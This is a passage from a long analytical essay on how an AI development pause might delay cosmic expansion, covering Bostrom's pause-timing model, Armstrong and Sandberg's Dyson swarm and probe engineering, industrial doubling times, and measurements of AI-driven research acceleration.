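or no wait at all if the result is negative. With a 50% risk today that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If the risk halves every year, four years is enough. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting does too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a middling speed.

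Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once advanced AI systems exist. When he adds this to his model, the best policy is usually to pause for a few months or a few years at that point. In many scenarios, it is also best to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Following it would delay the use of advanced AI by a few years at most, and might bring it forward overall.

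These results assume that someone can choose the date and carry out the pause well. Bostrom thinks a bungled pause could do more harm than good, and much of the harm he lists has little to do with lost time. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later, more important one. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Poor rules could also slow useful applications, and might delay expansion, without reducing the serious risks.

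### Why the delay might outlast the pause

OpenAI's first halt officially lasted two weeks, but some work stopped for longer. When the company announced the halt in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, were still on hold. Many other workloads were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

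A longer pause could make restarting much harder. Researchers would take other jobs, students would choose other subjects, and companies that supply specialised equipment might close. After the last Apollo landing in December 1972, nobody walked on the Moon for at least half a century, although engineers had already shown how to get there. The comparison is imperfect, because governments lost interest in paying for landings and no law prevented them, but it suggests that a large technical programme won't necessarily resume just because it could.

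AI development may be easier to restart than a rocket programme. Much of the knowledge is in papers, code and the models themselves, which are all cheap to store. If people keep using existing models during a halt to frontier training, many of the skills will survive too. A treaty that also banned research on algorithms for several decades would outlast most careers, and the next generation would have to relearn much from written records.

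Slower progress after a pause can add more delay than the restart. Suppose AI was 20 years away when a ten-year pause began, and that work afterwards proceeds at 80% of its old pace because of stricter rules or a smaller workforce. The remaining work then takes 25 years, so AI arrives 15 years late rather than ten. The extra delay grows with the amount of work left, so a permanent slowdown adds more delay after an early pause than after a late one.

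### Pauses that never end

Bostrom also worries that people might present a pause as brief and then never lift it, or keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Launching superintelligence could be put off repeatedly in this way even if everyone's preferences were consistent. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few decades, a new group with the same reasons will have replaced them by the time those decades have passed.

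Competition makes endless postponement less likely because each rival has an incentive to go first. Bostrom is therefore more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Of the kinds of pause he compares, a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. He also thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

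How long a pause lasts also depends on the condition for lifting it. OpenAI could meet its own condition in September by fixing a security problem. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would last until Congress created an agency and the agency wrote rules, which could take years if later politicians withheld money or disagreed about the rules. A statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. That prohibition could be permanent, because the support and the consensus may never come.

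A pause meant to be permanent would prevent expansion altogether only if it held everywhere and for good, and if expansion were impossible without the banned technology. If governments lifted the ban after a thousand years, expansion would only start late, provided that civilisation survived the wait. Using Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% per year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, the chance of such a catastrophe is about 1% over ten years, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

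A single expected delay that averages a late start with no start would be misleading, because expansion that never starts has no start date to average. It is clearer to give the probability that expansion never starts separately from the length of the delay if it does start. A rough estimate from the EA Forum is that a ten-year delay forfeits about a billionth of the attainable value. On that estimate, raising the probability of never starting by one in a billion would do as much damage as a ten-year delay.

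A small chance that a pause becomes permanent is therefore a much stronger argument against it than the stars lost while it lasts. By the same arithmetic, a supporter can argue that a pause makes expansion more likely to start if it prevents misaligned AI from destroying civilisation and leaving nothing that would settle the stars in a valuable way. The 1% risk over a ten-year pause counts against pausing only to the extent that advanced AI would have reduced it.

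## Energy, replication and launch

Whether a lasting delay to AI also delays the start of expansion depends on the engineering still needed before the first launch. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes one version of that engineering, from a small mine on Mercury to probes aimed at every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily aliens could have reached Earth, because easy travel between galaxies makes it harder to explain why nobody has seen aliens. This only required showing that the project was possible. They did not try to predict when humans would do it, and they doubt that humanity would ever devote itself so completely to one goal.

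They use exploratory engineering, which means studying machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly make. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so the paper treats self-replicating machines and AI as available "over the next few millennia, one way or another". Its best-known result is that a launch could follow within decades, counted from when those technologies exist.

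### A machine that copies itself

The design separates the replicator, which lands and makes copies, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rocket that slows it down.

Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper limit on the replicator's mass, 500 tonnes, from a design that Freitas published in 1980. That design used cautious assumptions and needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. A proposed molecular assembler would weigh only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, but nobody knows how to build one. They base their own figure of 30 grams on the acorn, which can weigh a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would also have to move about and extract materials from rock, so they allow it thirty times as much mass, including its AI and arms. Memory would add little because, by an estimate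 they cite, under three grams of DNA could hold all the data in the human world.

Nobody has built anything close to either machine. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers self-replication a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion. Laboratory results so far are modest. A self-copying factory needs motors for its diggers, pumps and printers, and *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes an attempt to print a motor. The researchers printed the parts but assembled them by hand, and the motor performed poorly because of its coils, which must be tightly wound to work well. MIT engineers have since printed a working motor on a printer that handles four materials, according to Fabbaloo's *MIT Engineers 3D Print Fully Functional Electric Motor* (2026).

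A printed motor is still a long way from a factory that mines its own ore, makes its own chips and assembles a second factory. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) described a fully robotic version as beyond current technology and proposed one that astronauts would supervise.

Faster thinking, by people or AI, would help most with the design. Engineers would still have to wait while a prototype made a copy, and they would probably want to see that copy make working copies of its own before they trusted it. These two generations of testing would take a thousand years with Freitas's machine and two months with one that copied itself in a month.

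### Slowing down on arrival

The launcher can stay at home, but in this design the probe carries everything it needs to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it must start with:

Δv = c tanh[*u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)].

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, *m*₀ is the mass before braking, *m*₁ is the mass afterwards, and *u* is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for matter-antimatter annihilation.

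The required mass rises steeply with speed. A fission rocket that stops a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs 31 tonnes at the start. From 80% of light speed it would weigh 32 million tonnes, and from 99% it would outweigh Jupiter. The paper therefore pairs each speed with a type of rocket that keeps the mass manageable, and rounds the masses up to 35 tonnes for fission at 50%, 15 tonnes for fusion at 80%, and 5 kg for antimatter at 99%.

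The authors admit that rocket efficiency is one of the design's two weakest points, along with dust. If the fission engine released half as much energy from its fuel as they assume, the 31 tonnes would become about 9,600. But they also leave out several ways of braking that might need far less fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against charged particles in the target galaxy. *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* (Armstrong, 2018) adds an idea from Eric Drexler, in which the probe ejects its payload, the payload opens a sail, and a laser on the probe slows the payload down. The payload then carries no fuel, so the rocket equation no longer applies to it.

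Braking is much easier for a slow probe. To stop from 1% of light speed, the same fission engine needs a starting mass only 29% greater than the mass it delivers, so even a 500-tonne replicator would need only about 140 tonnes of rocket.

### Which launches need a Dyson swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg propose powering launches to every reachable galaxy with a Dyson swarm that converts a third of the Sun's light into usable power. A launcher would convert half of that power into the probes' kinetic energy. They would send two slow probes or 40 fast ones to each galaxy, to allow for collisions with dust. The table includes a 1 kg probe that has no main braking rocket and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down on the way to very distant galaxies.

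| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Number of probes | Time to power the launch, 30 g replicator | The same, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

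The six hours in the paper's title is a measure of the energy needed in the fusion case, and is a poor guide to how long the launch would last. To finish in six hours, the launchers would have to fire 70,000 probes a second.

A launch on this scale is not feasible without a swarm. Ellery puts humanity's current power use at about 20 terawatts. If all of it went into the launcher, the fusion case would take more than four billion years. A partial swarm would be enough, however. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's light could power the same launch in 250 days, and capturing a millionth could do so in about 700 years.

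Going to the nearest stars takes far less energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10 kg seed probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which humanity uses in a little over two seconds. At 10% of light speed, its kinetic energy would equal what humanity uses in under four minutes. Ivliev imagines sending about one such probe a year, which over 10,000 years would be enough for every star within 100 light years.

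Even the heaviest replicator could make a journey like this. The 500-tonne machine would weigh about 640 tonnes with its braking rocket, and a launcher with 50% efficiency could accelerate it to 1% of light speed using as much energy as the world consumes in a little over three days. It would take more than four centuries to reach the nearest star, but the start date depends only on when it leaves.

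A first probe, a machine settlement around another star and a first self-replicating wave therefore do not need a Dyson swarm. Only the mass launch towards other galaxies needs one, and a partial swarm is enough. The hardest prerequisite for a self-replicating wave is probably the replicator.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would build their swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If half of the planet's mass became mirrors covering that area, each square metre would weigh 3.92 kg, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 79 minutes, so the difficulty is capturing it.

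The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors becomes usable power back at the planet. A tenth of that power launches material into space, and the rest is used to break chemical bonds and reprocess material, or is wasted. Half of the material is good enough for collectors, which take five years to make and place in the right orbit.

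The power supply stays constant for the first five years, jumps when the first new collectors start working, and jumps again five years later. These jumps gradually merge into smooth exponential growth. Mercury is fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. The final batch of material takes another five years to process, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

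Armstrong said in 2018 that the world could build the initial square kilometre of collectors in perhaps 15 years if everyone wanted to. He also called the Mercury schedule unrealistic, because builders would probably use large asteroids and finish sooner. His main assumption is that collectors can power mines that supply factories that make more collectors. If they can, he thinks the details hardly affect the result.

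### Why the doubling time sets the schedule

The *doubling time* is how long a self-expanding industry takes to double in size, counting both its machinery and its power supply. The number of doublings depends only on the ratio of final size to initial size. Growing from 10⁹ kg, about the mass of a very large factory complex, to 10²³ kg, roughly the scale of Mercury, is a factor of 10¹⁴ and takes log₂(10¹⁴), or about 46.5, doublings.

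| Doubling time | Time to grow from 10⁹ kg to 10²³ kg |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 11 months |
| 1 month | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 31 years |
| 1 year | 46.5 years |
| 5 years | 233 years |
| 70 years (growth of 1% a year) | about 3,200 years |

The last row is close to an estimate by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed such swarms in 1960. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) reports his view that growth of about 1% a year would reach the necessary scale in 3,000 to 4,000 years.

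People who discuss the Mercury plan online often treat its five years of processing as a doubling time. That cannot be right, because growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, which would then last 275 years. To finish in 36 years, the swarm has to double about every eight months. It can do this because each collector has many successors. On the paper's figures, a square kilometre of collectors powers the lifting of enough material for about 135 more each year. If *K* is this yearly yield and *L* is the processing time in years, steady growth at a rate *g* has to satisfy

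*g* = *K*e^(−*gL*).

With *K* = 135 and *L* = 5, the doubling time is about eight and a half months. Making the process ten times less productive (*K* = 13.5) lengthens it only to 13.5 months, whereas cutting the processing time to one year (*L* = 1) shortens it to 2.3 months. The plan is much less sensitive to energy than to how long material spends in factories and in transit.

The faster self-copying factories can multiply, the harder it is to make up for a late start by beginning with more equipment. If the first factory is ten years late and the doubling time is eight months, the builders would need about 33,000 times as much equipment to catch up, because ten years is 15 doublings. With a doubling time of one month, they would need 2¹²⁰ times as much, which is impossible.

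### How fast the industry could really grow

Estimates in online debates of how long it would take to build a swarm range from less than a year to about sixty years. Those who give the shortest estimates point out that grass can double its mass in about a month and that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars each year. They see no reason why advanced robots should need five years to turn rock into mirrors, and think days or weeks might be enough.

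Published estimates vary even more. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates that it would take about fifty years from the first spacecraft to build a swarm on Mars that could power the Earth, a tiny fraction of a full swarm. It suggested that this swarm could be supplying the Earth by 2090, but its schedule had the first large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which did not happen. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit* estimates that a complete Dyson sphere would probably take much longer than a thousand years, based partly on the centuries it took to build cathedrals and the Great Wall of China. The comparison is weak because the finished parts of a Dyson sphere could help build the rest, unlike those of a cathedral or a wall.

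Armstrong and Sandberg included the energy for refining in the nine tenths that isn't used for lifting, though some critics say they left it out. The critics are right that they left out the refineries, mines and factories, which would take material and time to build. If building these made growth ten times less productive, then by the equation above the swarm would take about 60 years instead of 36.

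Heat is a more serious problem. Removing most of Mercury in four years takes about 1.4 × 10²² watts of lifting power, and because only a tenth of the power supply goes to lifting, the planet has to receive ten times that much. If the other nine tenths became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Moving the refining into space would help but might not be enough, because launchers that wasted a tenth of their power would still produce nearly 400 times as much heat as the planet could radiate at 1,000 K. Staying at that temperature would lengthen the removal from four years to about 1,500, unless the builders added enormous radiators or the departing material carried the heat away. The paper mentions the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but its schedule doesn't include a limit on heat.

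(One critic went further and argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun. This is true of mirrors and lenses. It does not apply to collectors that turn sunlight into electricity and get rid of their waste heat somewhere else.)

Asteroids avoid much of this. They have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass, and miners could work on thousands of them at once. A swarm of thin foil would also need far less material than the Mercury design. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives a minimum mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kg for a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, because sunlight would blow away any foil lighter than 0.8 grams per square metre. That is roughly the mass of one large asteroid. From the same starting mass, building this swarm would take about ten fewer doublings than the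 Mercury design. A swarm a thousandth as large could still power the mass launch in 250 days, and its foil could come from an asteroid about 50 km across.

Keeping the collectors in place may be harder than Armstrong and Sandberg thought. They say existing orbit designs and small course corrections would deal with collisions. *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that collisions become harder to avoid as collectors grow larger and more numerous, and a swarm that surrounds a star needs an enormous number of them. However, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) shows that orbiting reflectors of the right shape and weight can stay stable without active control, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel to reduce collisions.

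Scarce materials, likely including argon for spacecraft engines and whatever the onboard computers need, could also slow growth to the rate at which miners find them. At this scale, even a factory that makes almost all of its own parts would need too much from Earth. If a millionth of the Mercury swarm's mass had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, that would be over 10¹⁷ kg, more than a billion times the mass that all rockets in history have put into orbit. Nuclear fuel might also run short. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kg of uranium, but their fission rockets burn uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. The 231 million fission probes would use more than a third of Mercury's uranium-235.

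Better design could shorten processing time and reduce the need for scarce elements, and it might allow machines to run hotter. But it cannot change how fast a surface radiates at a given temperature, and it can only partly reduce travel times. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft took over six years to reach orbit around Mercury, on a slow route that saved fuel. More powerful engines could cut the trip to a few months, but hardly to days.

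It seems possible to build a Dyson swarm within decades of the first self-sufficient factory. This is more plausible using foil and material from asteroids than using material from Mercury. No factory has ever copied itself, so there is no direct evidence for any particular doubling time.

### Industry in space today

The companies now closest to this kind of work plan to make satellites on the Moon. Kovac reported in August that Musk had presented the idea to SpaceX's investors (*Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, 2026). By November, SpaceX was also competing for a share of NASA's $10 billion in lunar base contracts (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, 2026). Ivliev describes a longer-term vision in which lunar factories make solar panels and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher sends 500 to 1,000 terawatts'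 worth of AI satellites into deep space each year. Ivliev calls the company's targets ambitions rather than proven engineering.

Even if SpaceX met its targets, adding a constant 1,000 terawatts of capacity a year would take over 100 billion years to match Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, so output has to keep doubling. A lunar factory would therefore affect the start date mainly if it could make more lunar factories.

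Asteroid mining is at an earlier stage. Companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars for it, but spacecraft have so far brought back only a little more than 100 grams of asteroid material, all on scientific missions.

### Building the launcher

Armstrong and Sandberg say little about the launcher. They mention coilguns, which pull a projectile along with magnetic coils, as well as lasers and particle beams, and they consider it very unlikely that none of these would work. For a gun, the main problem is length. A probe that feels a constant acceleration *a* needs a barrel of length

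(γ − 1)c²/*a*, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/c²)

and *v* is the final speed. At 100 times Earth's gravity, which is harsh but survivable for sturdy equipment, the fusion probe needs about 400 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is more than twice as far as Voyager 1 has travelled since 1977. The fission probe needs about 95 times the Earth–Sun distance, and the antimatter probe about 3,700 times. A stronger probe could use a shorter gun. At 10,000 times Earth's gravity, all of these lengths are a hundred times smaller.

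In practice, the gun would be a line of separate stations, each pushing the passing probe at exactly the right moment. Better design could make the stations lighter and the probes tougher, but the stations would still have to travel into position. At 100 km per second, their parts would take 19 years to reach the far end of the 400 AU gun. Each fusion probe, accelerating at 100 g, would then spend nearly five days in the gun, so the whole launch could not finish in six hours, however much power was available.

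A laser at home can push a probe by its reflective sail, which removes the need for a barrel and lets the acceleration be gentler and last much longer. But the beam loses efficiency as the probe speeds up, and it would endanger anything else in its path. Breakthrough Starshot is a proposal to send tiny sails to a nearby star this way. Ivliev, whose seed probe would be about a thousand times heavier than a Starshot sail, calls the project technically uncertain. Ellery cites an expectation that interstellar propulsion will become practical within half a century.

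A first self-replicating wave could use a much smaller launcher. Reaching 1% of light speed at 100 gravities would take a gun about twelve times as long as the distance to the Moon. If the fission engine worked as well as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the 500-tonne replicator could launch without a gun. The ship would leave the solar system with a mass of 830 tonnes, including enough fuel to speed up and stop.

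### Surviving the journey

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their probes can survive and repair anything weaker, and they send enough of them for one to get through. The number required for each galaxy is

*R* = e^(*dA*ρ),

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. With a front of one square centimetre they get *R* = 31, which they round up to 40. Because *R* is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise it to about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes per galaxy. The authors accept that reaching beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would then become problematic.

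A wider probe has the same effect on *R* as more dust, which is a problem for the heavier designs. With a frontal area of one square centimetre, the 35-tonne fission probe would be 18 km long even if it were solid uranium. A realistic rocket would be much wider and would need protection from dust. It might scan ahead with lasers, turn small grains into charged particles, deflect these with a magnetic field, and absorb whatever got through with a thick physical shield. On one rough estimate, a one-tonne payload would need 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and supporting equipment.

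A civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have enough energy to launch the heavier probes. Launching a trillion 50-tonne probes at 90% of light speed would use about three years of the full swarm's output under Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies. This is far more than six hours, but it would add little to a project that had already taken decades.

Electronics may be a harder problem than energy, because a probe bound for another galaxy could spend billions of years in flight under constant radiation. It would probably have to carry spare raw material and make its own replacement parts, and it would need a long-lasting power source. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, but because it decays so slowly, it gives off little power per kilogram. Engineers can speed up some ageing tests by using stronger radiation, but they can't observe a machine for a billion years before launching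 it. They would have to accept a high failure rate and send more probes.

A machine travelling at 1% of light speed would have to last four to five centuries to reach the nearest stars. That is about ten times as long as the Voyager probes have worked so far, which is more than four decades without physical repair. Dust would also do far less damage at that speed than at higher speeds.

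## How much of the work depends on advanced AI

Without further progress in AI, engineers might eventually build a self-copying factory, a launcher and electronics that last for centuries, but they would probably need a long time. How much a pause in AI development would delay the start of expansion depends on how much faster advanced AI would do the same work. Nobody has measured either pace, so any estimate has to rest on arguments about research and industry, and on what AI can do now.

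### From faster research to faster factories

AI may determine when cosmic expansion can start because it could speed up research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The number of human researchers grows slowly because people take decades to raise and train. AI labour can grow much faster because developers can buy more chips, run more copies of a model and make each copy more efficient. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at the same rate as AI labour. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems also do the research that improves AI, so each improvement speeds up the next.

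A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. If that speed-up applied evenly to everything a starship needs, the pass-through would be 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument from research to physical production. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they work. They guess that this makes workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the manual workforce doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains give about ten times today's physical output. The figure for firms looks optimistic to me, because the best firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and advice can't supply the machines.

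In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. An individual robot probably could not copy itself, but a network of factories could make all of its own parts and machines. In the third stage, very small machines build things even faster, because small objects, such as bacteria, take less time to make.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of a robot industry in two ways. The first starts with US manufacturers, whose physical capital is worth about twice their annual output. If they made nothing but more capital, it would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the average worker's pace, its labour is worth about $240,000 a year, and it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories costs more than renting space in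 old ones, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and free AI labour lowers it to about one. Both methods use today's prices, which would change greatly in an economy full of robots. The note is also inconsistent, because its appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Damon Binder reached a similar figure using a different method, in an interview for Forethought's podcast. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. He found that it could double about once a year, even with heavy regulation.

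Later doublings could be quicker. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of the robot industry to double after every one to five doublings in its size. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds six years. Physical limits would stop this acceleration at some point, and Davidson and Hadshar use the fastest-breeding animals as a guide to where. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

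A self-copying robot industry would supply much of what a self-replicating probe needs. But its factories might cover a whole region, and engineers would still have to fit the same abilities into a few hundred tonnes. AI would help design the probe and would also have to run it, since it would carry no crew. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot industry to take off only after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. If they are right, delaying advanced AI by a year delays self-copying factories by about a year, whether the factories then double every week or every two years.

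### What AI research agents can do now

The best evidence about the first step, automated research, comes from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks and uses their times to measure difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

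The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of a horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

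Results from companies' own work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that people intervened in over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

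*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may arise because real research requests can turn out to be impossible, while METR's tasks have known solutions or clear scores. Even so, a model that completes a day-long benchmark task can't be relied on for a day of ordinary research.

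METR made the most direct measurement of AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the redactions also cover its analysis of bottlenecks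 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Doubling the pace of AI progress seems to take far more than double the research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

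### From software to machines

None of these studies tested whether AI can build physical things. METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which suggests that AI may improve in a similar way elsewhere from a lower starting point. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks one result.

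AI models seem particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers have made the fastest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because models can then practise millions of times by trial and error.

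A self-copying factory falls between these categories. It is easy to check whether a copy works, but each check takes as long as the factory needs to make one. A model therefore could not train on real factories the way it trains on code. It would have to learn mostly in simulation, and it would learn the wrong things if the simulation left out dust, wear or impurities in the ore.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be automated later. Physical tasks vary more, and much less data exists on how people do them. They estimate that robots double in efficiency every one to four years, and AI algorithms in a year or less. A company can run millions of copies of a newly trained model at once, but would need years to build millions of robots after perfecting the design. Fast progress in software is therefore weak evidence for fast progress in machinery, but better evidence that AI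 could soon take over design work, of which a starship needs a lot.

### How much physical limits absorb

Industry is already short of things that faster thinking cannot supply. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 found that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centres. Factories commonly take one to two years to build. A reactor or replicator must run for a long time before anyone knows how it ages.

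A simple model shows how much such limits matter. Suppose that, without advanced AI, a fraction *s* of a project's time goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, and that AI does everything else *m* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

*k* = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*],

which can never exceed 1/*s*. If a quarter of the time goes on construction and tests, even infinitely fast thinking speeds up the project only fourfold. Thomas Kwa uses the same reasoning about programming, where faster coding cannot raise output beyond a certain point if the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck.

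Putting *k* into the earlier formula for the pass-through, 1 − 1/*k*, gives

pass-through = (1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*m*).

With *s* at a quarter and *m* at 100, physical limits reduce the hundredfold speed-up to less than fourfold, but the pass-through is still 0.74. Physical limits would have to take up more than half of the project's time to keep the pass-through below a half however large *m* is.

Economists often use a less strict model in which labour can partly make up for a shortage of equipment. In Cotra's calculation, for example, multiplying labour by *m* speeds up research by *m* raised to the power *a*, where *a* is one half if labour and experiments matter equally. A hundred times the labour then makes research ten times as fast, and the pass-through is 0.9. If experiments matter much more in spacecraft engineering than in software, *a* might be only 0.1. The same labour would then speed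 up the work by a factor of 1.6, and the pass-through would be 0.37.

Both models assume that people work on the physical steps during the pause. They could do some of this work, such as connecting solar farms to the grid and testing rocket engines and dust shields. But engineers can't test a replicator before it has been designed. If AI has to produce the design, testing can't begin until that AI arrives, so a pause delays the end of testing by the full length of the pause. Slow tests make the start date later in either case, but they reduce the effect of a pause only if engineers can run them before the AI arrives.

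People who expect an industrial explosion reply that AI would remove many of these limits. Transformers are scarce mostly because there are too few factories and skilled workers to make them, and robots could supply both. Davidson and Hadshar note that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. Binder does not consider scarce materials a hard barrier either, though he accepts that thermodynamics limits how fast industry can grow.

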